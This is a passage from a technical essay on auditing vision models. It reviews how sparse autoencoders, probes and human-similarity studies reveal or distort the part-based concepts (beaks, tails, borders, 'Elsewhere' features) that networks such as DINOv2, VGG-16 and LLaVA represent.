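With a vocabulary of 32,000, a rank of 1 scores 1, a rank of 8 scores about 0.8, and a rank of 179 scores 0.5. Each region gets the score of its highest-scoring patch.

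The largest model tested, LLaVA 13B, had average scores ranging from 0.82 for the parts of people to 0.92 for the parts of cows. Birds scored 0.90, roughly third place. These scores can't be compared directly with 34 out of 105 because they aren't the percentage of parts that the model identified.

Much of this ability depended on the rest of the animal. When Takishita and colleagues blocked the flow of information between a part's patches and the rest of the picture in both the image network and the language model, the scores dropped considerably, although a person's leg remained easy to identify. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference. When they blocked it only in the image network, the language model made up for most of the loss. So the word "tail" may be readable from a patch partly because the model has used other patches to identify the animal as a cat.

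The image network in these models is a version of CLIP, one of the two networks that Klotz and colleagues studied. CLIP's SAE latents match bird attributes poorly, but part names can still be easy to read from its patches. A language model only has to recover a simple name such as "wing" from a patch, while the SAE test requires a few latents to match an attribute such as "striped wing" across whole photographs. The result also depends on which model identifies the parts, since CLIP's own text network was much worse at this than the language models.

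The scores would be easier to interpret if they were compared with scores for other patches of the same animal. If "tail" also ranks highly for a cat's ear, the model may only be representing that cats have tails. The test also checks only for a name that the researchers chose in advance, in a region they had already marked. In a harder test, Takishita and colleagues labelled each patch with its highest-ranked name and compared the labels with people's outlines of the parts. LLaVA 13B's average overlap was about 15%, compared with 22% for a model trained to outline things in pictures. The patches are too coarse to follow an outline closely, which explains some of the low score. But an auditor may still get a more encouraging answer by asking whether a patch shows a beak than by asking what it shows.

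## What networks represent that no part name covers

Counting the features that match a part does not show what the other features do. Annotators could not name most of the filters in AlexNet, even when they could use any word. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) extracted features from a network without using a list of parts, worked out which ones mattered for particular tasks, and only then tried to describe them.

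The network was DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures and did well on the visual anagrams. It represents each of the 256 patches in a picture with a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It also has five tokens that don't correspond to any patch. One summarises the picture, and the other four, called registers, can store information about the whole picture.

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on tokens from 1.4 million photographs. Its dictionary has 32,000 latents, which they call concepts, and eight are active for each token. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to learn a different dictionary in each training run, so the researchers required every direction in theirs to be a weighted average of activity that real pictures produce. The dictionary accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the tokens.

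### Which concepts matter for a task

To use DINOv2 for a task, such as recognising rabbits, researchers train a linear probe on its tokens. Let x be a token's activity, w the probe's weights for "rabbit", zᵢ the activity of concept i, and dᵢ that concept's direction. The token's rabbit score is then approximately

w · x ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + …

so each concept makes a separate contribution. Its importance is

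(the average of zᵢ) × (w · dᵢ)

where the average covers all tokens in all the test pictures.

A weak concept that covers most of a picture can outrank a strong one that covers a corner. Suppose two concepts have the same w · d, but one has an activity of 5 on ten patches and the other has an activity of 1 on 200. Their totals are 50 and 200. This ranking is reasonable because the classifier that goes with DINOv2 averages the patches (and also uses the summary token).

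The measure can also rate a concept as important for both "rabbit" and "fox" when the concept adds the same amount to both scores and so doesn't help tell them apart. An auditor who wants to know why the classifier chose one species of bird over another should compare a concept's contributions to the two scores.

### Everywhere except on the rabbit

For many kinds of object, the few most important concepts include one for the object itself or one of its parts, which gives some support to part names. But they typically also include what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept, which is active across much of the picture but not on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit on a lawn, it is active on the grass and not on the rabbit.

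Such a concept vanishes when someone removes the rabbit, although the grass is still there, so it does not just detect background. To find out what it depends on, the researchers hid random portions of a picture, running the network 8,000 times for each explanation. For each point, they averaged the concept's activity over the runs in which that point was visible. The most important region was the animal, where the concept itself is inactive.

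Fel and colleagues describe the content of these concepts as "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that spreading the evidence around helps when something hides part of the object, since patches elsewhere still count towards the average.

The "not" could instead be an artifact of the SAE's limit of eight active concepts per token. On the rabbit's patches, more specific concepts for ears or fur may take up all eight places, and an SAE that allowed more might find the same concept there too. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that the design of an SAE can affect where its latents appear in other ways. Under either explanation, the concept still depends on the rabbit and not on the grass.

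For the bird classifier, suppose an auditor highlights where a feature is active in fifty photographs and sees reeds in nearly all of them. The feature could detect reeds, or it could be an Elsewhere concept for a marsh bird. The photographs can't distinguish the two, but edited ones can:

| Photograph | Reeds feature | Elsewhere feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bird among reeds | Active on the reeds | Active on the reeds |
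| Same bird on a lawn | Inactive | Active on the lawn |
| Reeds without the bird | Active on the reeds | Inactive |

An auditor who stopped at the first row could report that the classifier relies on the background when it is responding to the bird. Network Dissection could make the same mistake automatically, because it labels a feature by the region it overlaps. Conversely, someone who has heard of Elsewhere concepts might mistake a real reed detector for one, so the auditor has to make the edits in each case.

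### Borders, depth and blur

Fel and colleagues also studied segmentation, the task of marking which areas of a picture belong to which object. The fifty most important concepts for this task were all active along the edges of objects. Their examples include animals' ears, the sides of towers and the spines of sea urchins. An auditor who saw only the animals might label such a concept "ear" and not expect it to respond to a tower.

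These borders separate the object from whatever is behind it, unlike the boundaries Hoffman and Richards wrote about, which divide an object into parts. A part list has no entry for these borders because every part visible in the outline has one.

The third task was to estimate depth. DINOv2 received no depth information in training, but a linear probe can read depth from its tokens quite well. The researchers altered pictures in five ways, such as warping them to distort perspective or filtering them to remove shadows, and measured how the hundred most important concepts responded. The concepts formed three main groups. One responds to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance. Another responds to shadows and gradual changes in lighting. The third responds to sudden changes in the amount of fine detail, much like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Many concepts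 responded to more than one kind of cue, so the groups overlap.

Hundreds of other concepts are active only on the registers, compared with one that is active only on the summary token. The register concepts seem to represent properties of the whole picture, including motion blur, lighting style, wide-angle lens distortion, and the patterns of light that water casts. Since registers have no location in the picture, an auditor who inspects only maps of active patches will never see these concepts.

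That could matter if, for example, most photographs of swifts were blurred because swifts fly fast. But the classifier described above uses the patches and the summary token, and doesn't use the registers directly. A concept confined to the registers is part of what DINOv2 represents, but it can affect that classifier only if the information also reaches other tokens.

### Regions around typical examples

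Fel and colleagues' Minkowski Representation Hypothesis says that DINOv2's activity is built from reference points called archetypes, which come in groups. One group might contain kinds of animal, another colours, and another textures. A patch of rabbit would be close to "rabbit" in the first, "brown" in the second and "fluffy" in the third. They suspect that this should replace the account used so far, in which each concept is a direction and more activity along it means more of the concept.

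More exactly, if aᵢⱼ is archetype j in group i, a token's activity is

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, where zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

and i runs over the few groups that apply to the token. Each group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, and the network adds these averages together. (A Minkowski sum is the set of all totals you can get by picking one point from each of several shapes.) A concept is then a region around one or more archetypes.

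Peter Gärdenfors had already proposed that human concepts are regions of this kind, with typical examples as their focal points. If the hypothesis is true, DINOv2's concepts resemble human ones in form, but their boundaries may differ.

Part of the argument comes from how transformers work. Each attention head gives a token a weighted average of vectors from the picture's tokens, and each layer adds up the results from several heads, which automatically produces sums of the right form. But the vectors that a head averages change from picture to picture, so this doesn't establish that there are fixed landmarks for "rabbit" or "brown".

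Fel and colleagues also found that mixtures of about ten archetypes per picture could reconstruct its tokens as accurately as the SAE. The comparison somewhat favors the archetypes, because they are chosen for each picture, while the SAE uses the same dictionary for all of them. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say other kinds of geometry could produce the same results.

If they are right, auditors face a new difficulty, because different groups can produce the same activity. As a one-dimensional example, suppose one group can contribute anything from 0 to 1 and another anything from 0 to 2. Their total ranges from 0 to 3, but so does the total of two groups that each contribute from 0 to 1.5. Someone who sees only the totals can't tell which pair of groups produced them. Even if a network built its activity from groups that people could name, an auditor might need to examine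 earlier layers and attention weights to find them.

### Which is the odd one out?

Fel and colleagues described a network's concepts without comparing them with people's. That comparison requires describing both in the same way, and a common method is the odd-one-out task. People see pictures of three objects and pick the one that is least like the other two. The third object changes which similarities matter. A parrot goes with a dog if the third object is a hammer, but perhaps with an aeroplane if the third object is a sofa.

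From many such choices, researchers can work out a set of dimensions. They give each object a score on every dimension, with no negative scores and as few non-zero ones as possible. The similarity Sₐᵦ of objects a and b is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their scores. For objects a, b and c, the probability that a person puts a and b together is

exp(Sₐᵦ) / [exp(Sₐᵦ) + exp(Sₐ꜀) + exp(Sᵦ꜀)]

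Suppose there are only two dimensions, with these made-up scores:

| Object | Animal | Flies |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 0 | 1 |

The parrot has a similarity of 1 to the dog and 0.8 to the aeroplane, and the dog and the aeroplane have a similarity of 0. The model predicts that 46% of people will pick the aeroplane as the odd one out, 37% the dog and 17% the parrot. A computer adjusts the scores until such predictions fit people's real choices as well as possible. The dimensions have no names until someone looks at the objects that score highest on each one and suggests a name.

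Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this method to people and to VGG-16 in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025, first posted in 2024). The human data were 4.7 million choices among 1,854 objects. For the network, the researchers used the activity in its second-to-last layer to find the most similar pair in each of 20 million trios, and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out.

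The study found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Raters found the meaning unclear for 7.35% of the human dimensions and 8.57% of the network's. But most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, such as food or animals. The network had more dimensions that concerned how things look, such as being round or green, or that mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP.

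Similarities between pairs of objects had a correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16. A few single dimensions matched better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these matches could be misleading. One of VGG-16's dimensions looked like "animal", but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high, possibly because many photographs of animals include a cage. A dimension for string also covered other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

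This is worrying for auditors because the network's dimensions had passed the usual checks. Mahner and colleagues had highlighted the image regions that affected each dimension, generated pictures to maximise it, and edited colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results mostly agreed with the labels, and the cages showed up only when they compared the network directly with people.

It is less clear how much the difference between "what things are" and "how things look" matters. People judging similarity can use everything they know about an object, including what it is for. VGG-16 is an old network that learned only to classify pictures, and the researchers inferred its choices from its activity. They accept that people may also rely mainly on appearance when they first recognise an object.

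Models trained on language may represent objects more as people do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which also accepts pictures. The choices yielded 66 dimensions for each model, which were easy to interpret and strongly aligned with the human ones. However, these models were trained on a great deal of human writing about objects, and their answers are weaker evidence about their internal features than measurements of their activity would be.

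### Lizards among the plants

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) looked for the level of abstraction at which networks and people diverge. They collected human choices for three kinds of image trio and compared them with the choices implied by several networks' activity. They then trained the networks further to make them more like people and retested them. Random choices would match people's 33% of the time.

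| Trio | Match before | Match after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind and one of another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The networks were already good at the last kind of trio, which resembles ordinary classification. They did worst on trios of broadly different things, where one classifier was barely better than chance. That classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, its representations of lizards were closer to those of other animals.

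The scores above human agreement are less impressive than they look. The researchers compared networks with the majority's choice, which is easier to match than the choice of one person who may be in the minority.

Collecting human choices for millions of new trios would have been too expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large model to imitate the 4.7 million existing choices. They then used that model's choices for ten million trios of new photographs to train the other networks. The training also helped with ordinary picture classification, improving accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when the networks had one labelled example per category. Human-like groupings therefore seem to contain useful information that standard training misses, not just human habits.

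Such training might also make part names fit better, but nobody has shown that here. The training rewards a network for grouping whole objects as people do, and Mahner and colleagues found that VGG-16 and people often made the same choice for different reasons. A network could learn to group lizards with other animals without learning a feature for tails.

### What raters could not name

Every mismatch so far can be described in ordinary words, though not with the name of a part. The descriptions are "everywhere except on the rabbit", "along the edge of the object", "blurred", and "animals, but also cages". On this evidence, the problem is with lists of parts, not with human language.

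People are more likely to report the features they can describe. Fel and colleagues described a few families out of 32,000 concepts, mostly by examining the ones that mattered most for three tasks. To find out how often descriptions fail, researchers have to choose features without regard to whether they make sense.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, came close to doing this. They derived 50 dimensions from each of 162 networks, using the similarities between 22,248 pictures of objects, and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. For each of 1,059 representative dimensions, they also asked people whether the 64 highest-scoring pictures shared a kind of object or idea, a similar appearance, both, or neither.

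Raters answered "neither" for 4% of the dimensions that recurred most and 78% of those that recurred least. The common dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better (42% correct, compared with 37% for the less common ones and 33% for guessing). Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had likewise found dimensions that recur across very different networks, and some of these dimensions encode high-level properties of what a picture shows.

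The features that many networks share tend to be the ones that people understand, which helps auditors. But the less common dimensions contributed just as much, on average, to the similarities within each network, so auditors can't dismiss them.

The 78% applies only to the least common dimensions, so it isn't the share of a network's features that language can't describe. The raters saw only pictures and couldn't edit them to test a guess, so some of these dimensions may have simple descriptions that nobody has found. But the raters may also have been too quick to accept labels for other dimensions. For example, the strongest pictures for an Elsewhere concept would all contain a rabbit, so "rabbit" would be an easy but incomplete label. The study also didn't test whether the networks' answers depend on the dimensions that raters couldn't describe.

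The choice of layer could also matter. Mahner and colleagues' 2025 study and the 2026 study both focus on the second-to-last layer, but Pajot and colleagues found that the layer closest to human judgements of shape varied between networks. In transformers trained on captioned pictures, this was a middle layer. The 2026 study did repeat its ratings at three earlier depths, where the more common dimensions were again easier to interpret.

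So an auditor has good reason to extend a part list with ordinary words for borders, lighting, blur and a feature's position relative to the object, but much less reason to expect the extended list to cover everything. Some of what remains may be like AlphaZero's chess concepts, which were useful but hard to put into words. An audit of the bird classifier should therefore list the named features and also state how much of each species score comes from features nobody has managed to describe.

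## Do the measuring tools impose the vocabulary they report?

Both the auditor's tools and the network affect how much of a species score remains undescribed. An auditor may find features for beaks and bellies because the network divides birds that way, or because the tool can report little else.

### Labels chosen in advance

Network Dissection can only match a unit to a concept on its list. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this with the "bad lot" argument from the philosophy of science. The best explanation in a limited set can still be false, because the true one may not be in the set. If a unit responds to the border between a bird's neck and breast, and the list contains only "neck" and "torso", the best match will be one of those two.

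With concept activation vectors, another method that Räz reviews, the auditor chooses the concept. The auditor collects pictures of striped bellies and random other pictures, then trains a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe's direction represents the concept, and the auditor measures how closely it lines up with the direction for a particular species. The auditor is not limited to a fixed list of concepts, but the result depends on the pictures used. If most of the striped bellies belong to birds among reeds, the direction will partly represent reeds.

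Räz traces the difficulty to the difference between a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, and its meaning, which includes its connections to other concepts. An auditor can supply only part of an extension, and many concepts with different meanings fit that part.

Feature visualisation, which Olah's team used to check the dog-head detector, generates an image instead of relying on example pictures. But a person still has to interpret that image, and its appearance depends on the constraints that make it look natural. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that people can deliberately build networks that produce misleading visualisations.

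### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

In 1960, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. A speaker points towards a rabbit in the grass and says "gavagai". As *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains, the word could mean "rabbit", "temporal stage of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and each translation fits everything the linguist can observe. Pointing doesn't settle the meaning, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to part of one.

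Räz applies this to networks, which may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) makes the same comparison for a vision system whose label "wolf" refers to snow.

The auditor is in a better position than the linguist in this analogy. Undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so no observation can separate the two translations, but an auditor can test the network on a picture of snow without a wolf. An auditor can also use a picture of a beak on its own to help distinguish a feature for beaks from one for beaks attached to birds. If two labels led to the same prediction for every possible picture, an auditor who only wanted to predict the feature's activity wouldn't need to choose between them. The choice would still matter for the separate claim that the network represents the beak as part of the bird.

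*Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) argues that people can learn words despite endless possible meanings because they find some more plausible than others. This presumably works best when the speaker and the learner find similar meanings plausible. An auditor will likewise prefer "beak" to "pale triangle beside a dark spot", but training won't necessarily give a network the same preference.

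People can also seem to understand a feature when they don't. In a common test, they see pictures that activate a feature strongly and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new pictures has the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating pictures show that the feature doesn't detect corn, so people can answer correctly by ruling out the corn, even though they would struggle to say what the feature does detect. As a control, the researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with uninformative ones. Anyone who still scores above 50% must be doing so without understanding the feature. The earlier proposal to compare people who see the label "striped belly" with people who see examples would need a similar control.

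### The shapes an autoencoder can find

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but each design still favours concepts of a particular shape, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions*.

Once the encoder has scored each latent, it replaces the list of scores v with the nearest list that the design allows:

g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

Here S is the set of allowed lists. The ReLU design allows any list without negative numbers. TopK also limits the list to k non-zero numbers. JumpReLU, which combines two steps of this kind, sets every score below a threshold to zero. For v = (3, 2.5, 1, −2), the results are:

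| Design | Result | Concepts that suit a single latent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3, 2.5, 1, 0) | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2 | (3, 2.5, 0, 0) | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK, k = 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | Those that differ from the rest in direction and are all about equally complex |

Suppose short, medium and long bills lie in that order along a line in a layer's activity. A ReLU latent is active on only one side of a flat boundary, so it can't be active for medium bills without also being active for short or long ones. TopK latents compete with one another, which gives their active regions more flexible shapes. But TopK uses the same number of latents for a concept that varies in two ways as for one that varies in fifty.

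Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the best latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 for one it couldn't. TopK did rather poorly on both. In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs did so for nearly all clusters and settings.

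The researchers then built a new design, SpaDE, which measures how far the activity is from a set of learned reference points. Its best latents had an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster in the first test. They also matched DINOv2's activity for ten kinds of object better than the other designs, with perfect scores for four of the ten, including tench and French horns. Other SpaDE latents responded to fish fins, church windows, and the eyes, ears and snouts of dogs.

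So latents for parts can emerge without a list of parts. But Hindupur and colleagues didn't count the parts the other designs found, so it's unclear whether SpaDE is better at finding them. They also chose the artificial clusters to violate the older designs' assumptions. And they studied only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a photograph can show a beak and a belly at once.

They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". This seems too strong, because auditors can combine latents. If one ReLU latent is active for all but short bills and another for all but long bills, both are active only for medium bills. Zhang and colleagues tested such combinations on an artificial concept surrounded by others. The best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, but requiring seven latents to be active at once raised it to 0.887. For photographs of tench, requiring five raised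 the score from 0.446 to 0.768. An SAE's design therefore limits what one latent can match more than what the whole dictionary contains.

### A beak latent that is silent on hawks

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for a language model with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. A "beak" latent might similarly split into latents for hooked, conical and long thin beaks. Splitting is fairly harmless, since the auditor can rejoin the latents with "or".

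Feature absorption is more deceptive. Suppose a network represents an ordinary beak by a direction d₁ and a hooked beak by d₁ + d₂, where d₂ stands for the hook. Of 1,000 pictures of beaks, 200 show hooked ones. Two dictionaries can reconstruct all of them perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active latents, ordinary beak | Active latents, hooked beak | Total for 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 1 | 2 | 1,200 |
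| d₁ and d₁ + d₂ | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it has fewer active latents. Its d₁ latent points exactly in the beak direction, and the pictures that activate it most strongly all show beaks. But it doesn't activate on hawks, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't recognise a hawk's beak as a beak.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features. Their SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but showed absorption when one occurred only together with another. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that was active for most words beginning with S but inactive on "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the information that the word starts with S. Switching off the "short" latent greatly affected the model's ability to identify the first letter, but had no significant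 effect once they removed the latent's "starts with S" component. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with the dictionary's size and sparsity.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". Absorption and splitting both turn a hierarchy, such as beaks and hooked beaks, into mutually exclusive categories. A part ontology is also a hierarchy, so an SAE may break it up even if the network represents it.

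Some apparent absorption may have another cause. When Zhang and colleagues re-examined the first-letter task, the latent that best covered a letter matched it in only 5% of cases. The latent for S, for example, was closer to "s near the start of the word", and many of the words it missed activated a latent for "st" that also covered "estanding". The latents' categories overlapped the human ones but also extended beyond them. If a beak latent doesn't activate on hawks, the cause could therefore be absorption, or the latent's category may never have quite matched "beak". To check whether the dictionary has missed something, the auditor can train a probe on the beaks of other birds and test it on hawks. If the probe works, the network represents what these beaks have in common, even though the latent doesn't show it.

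Ordinary SAEs also treat the patches of a picture as unrelated. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that shuffling the patches' activity leaves the training objective unchanged, although neighbouring patches usually have similar content. Adjacent patches of a belly may therefore activate different latents, leaving holes in the map of a "belly" latent. The researchers added a preference for neighbouring patches to share latents, while still allowing for local details. This improved recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On DINOv2, the latents covered whole regions better, but reconstruction was less accurate, mainly for fine detail.

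The researchers say that concepts aren't found in such fine detail. That is doubtful for parts, since a bird's eye or the tip of its bill may fill only a patch or two. A preference for smooth regions also makes latents look more like the outlines annotators draw, whether or not the network works that way.

### Concepts that vary by degrees

Some concepts, such as temperatures, colours and years, vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents them. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop in the model's activity. When the researchers gradually moved the activity from the point for Wednesday to the point for Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the loop affects what the model does.

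An SAE could capture such a curve with a few latents that are active all along it, or divide it into sections with one latent for each. The five designs the researchers tested did something in between, using many partly redundant latents, far more than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. When the curve represented years, some latents were active once every ten years and others indicated the decade. When it represented days of the week, the boundaries between the latents' regions reflected each design's assumptions.

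Birds' bills range from straight to strongly hooked. If a network represented this range as a continuous scale, an SAE might still split it into "straight", "slightly curved" and "hooked", and a differently designed SAE might put the boundaries elsewhere. An auditor would then report three concepts where the network had one scale. CUB's attributes also divide bill shape into categories, so a close match between latents and attributes could simply mean that the SAE and the annotators had divided the scale in similar places. The evidence for this kind of splitting comes from a language model, and nobody has shown it for bills.

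Auditors can try to regroup the pieces by finding latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each is active. This method recovered the families for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one the researchers hadn't been looking for, which represents degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked much less well. The researchers regard regrouping as a workaround, because the quality of the groups is limited by the quality of the original latents.

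### Scoring the explanations

Since every design has its own biases, it would be useful to have a score for how well people can understand the resulting latents. Language-model researchers often use an autointerpretability score, which measures how well a description of a latent predicts its activity. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to pictures as follows:

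1. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and have a vision-language model write a caption for each square.
2. Take five pictures that strongly activate a latent, and give a language model the captions together with the latent's activity in each square, from 0 to 10. The language model describes what the squares with high activity have in common.
3. Take five more strongly activating pictures and five random ones. Give the language model only the captions and its own description, and have it predict the activity in each square.
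4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01 in the configuration where the researchers tried it, so the captions carry useful information.

In a user study, people did the same task with the pictures themselves. The researchers recruited 21 people and excluded five whose descriptions were missing or too vague, leaving 16. The study used only two latents, one for branches and one for water, to keep the task manageable. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88 on them, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 pictures, the human and automatic scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the score tracks human understanding in general, and neither latent represented a part of a bird.

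Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the score with six standard measures of SAEs, using 27 combinations of design, network and dataset. Most combinations reconstructed more than 90% of the variance in the network's activity, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. The score did not correlate strongly with any of the six measures. Among the six, only three pairs had correlations stronger than 0.6, and two of these went in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. For instance, sparser dictionaries contained more near-duplicate directions, when they were expected to have more distinct ones.

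One of the standard measures, the monosemanticity score, is supposed to be high when the pictures that activate a latent resemble one another. As Chiaburu and colleagues calculate it, the score for n pictures is

(1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ, leaving out the pairs with i = j

where aᵢ is the latent's activity for picture i, scaled from 0 to 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of pictures i and j. The formula doesn't correct for how many pictures activate the latent. A latent that is fully active for ten identical pictures out of 1,000 scores about 0.00009, while one that is fully active for all 1,000 scores 0.1 if their average similarity is only 0.1. The second latent is useless as a label for anything, so it is unsurprising that this measure disagreed with the autointerpretability score.

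The 27 combinations also include only three SAE designs, and a dictionary's sparsity depends almost entirely on its design. The correlations therefore reflect differences between designs more than properties of individual latents. Even so, the results are a good reason not to substitute any one of these measures for the others.

The autointerpretability score also has its own vocabulary. The researchers told the captioning model to describe "texture, shapes, and colors", which did little to prompt any mention of parts. In one example, a latent had an activity of 5 for a square captioned as a grassy field and 6 for one captioned as a blue and white sky. The language model described the latent as responding to green vegetation. This description scored 0.76 even though it left out the sky.

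### When different instruments agree

A defender of these tools can reply that every instrument has assumptions, and that agreement between instruments with different assumptions would be evidence that a feature isn't an artifact of any one instrument. Räz recommends this approach, known as robustness analysis. It began in population biology with the slogan that "truth is at the intersection of independent lies".

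Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 25% chance that a feature detects beaks. A method labels it a beak feature 90% of the time if it is one, and 30% of the time if it isn't. A positive result raises the probability to 50%. A second positive result, from an independent method with the same error rates, raises it to 75%, and a third raises it to 90%. But if the second and third methods always make the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 50%.

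Agreement between ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume flat boundaries. Feature visualisation and concept activation vectors are more independent of each other, since only feature visualisation depends on optimising an image. But the same people interpret the results of both methods, and they may prefer to name parts.

For a beak, the auditor could start with a probe trained on labelled beaks and two dictionaries trained without the labels, one TopK and one SpaDE. A group of latents could count as a single feature, since a dictionary may split one feature across several latents. The auditor would then compare the features' activity on the same new pictures, not the names people gave them. The pictures should include hawks, ducks, birds with their beaks painted out, beaks without birds, and things that only look like beaks, such as the spout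 of a watering can. As a control, the auditor could repeat the comparison with untrained dictionaries, as Klotz and colleagues did in their matching tests.

If all three features responded to beaks of every kind and to nothing else, "beak" would be a well-supported label. If they all responded to spouts but not to ducks' flat bills, their agreement would be evidence of a real category in the network that differs from the human concept of a beak. Shared errors like these are especially informative because tools with different assumptions are unlikely to produce them by chance. If only the probe responded as the label predicts, the auditor should suspect that the category came from the annotators.

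## Do explanations in terms of parts show what a model relies on?

Even if several tools agree that a feature responds to beaks, the feature may carry information from the rest of the bird. In that case, an auditor who reports that the classifier "used the beak" would be wrong about what the classifier relied on, even though the feature is active at the beak.

### How the rest of the bird gets into a beak feature

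Attention in a vision transformer mixes information between patches, so after a few layers the activity at the beak's position can include information about the belly, the feet and the reeds.

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much information leaks between parts. They trained linear probes to predict attributes from the activity at a single part, such as the colour of the wing from the activity at the head. Part specificity is the probes' average precision from the part an attribute describes minus their average precision from the wrong parts. For DINOv3 on images of birds, it was only 0.019, so the wrong parts were almost as informative as the right one.

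This could happen simply because a bird's head and wings often have similar colours. The researchers therefore repeated the test with attention between parts blocked from the first layer onward, so that activity at the head could depend only on the head. Specificity rose to 0.070. For photographs of faces, where wearing a hat is a poor predictor of smiling, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. Across the seven networks they tested both ways, blocking attention roughly doubled average specificity for birds and increased it sevenfold for faces.

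Leakage matters more in medicine, where a model might recognise a disease by a drain that doctors have already inserted. In a network trained on chest X-rays, the most predictive region overlapped the diseased area 53% of the time. Blocking attention raised this to 62%, but more than half of the improvement came from collapsed lung, one of the ten conditions.

### Tracing a feature to its causes

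Auditors can also work backwards from a feature to the patches that activate it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) does this for SAE latents in CLIP. Its method attributes a latent's activation at one position to patches of the input image, working back through the network layer by layer.

One latent, labeled "Despair", was most active on a patch of empty floor, but its activation was attributed mainly to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. It was active only when pills appeared together with a frowning face. Another latent seemed to detect open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label.

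To test the method, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches in order of credit. The latent's activity recovered faster than when they added patches in order of how active the latent was at each one. This is evidence that the credited patches help cause the activity, although a few patches on a blank background are unlike the network's usual inputs.

The researchers also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Latents with misleading locations were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% in layer 22. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. If this figure is typical, an auditor can usually trust a latent's location but still needs to check it.

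We can know what causes a feature without knowing how it affects the output. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to trace influence forwards as well. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activity, while a transcoder imitates the calculation that turns the layer's input into its output, so researchers can follow a feature's effects into later layers. In icons for "angry", features for concrete things such as fire and faces contributed to the abstract answer, and interventions supported this account.

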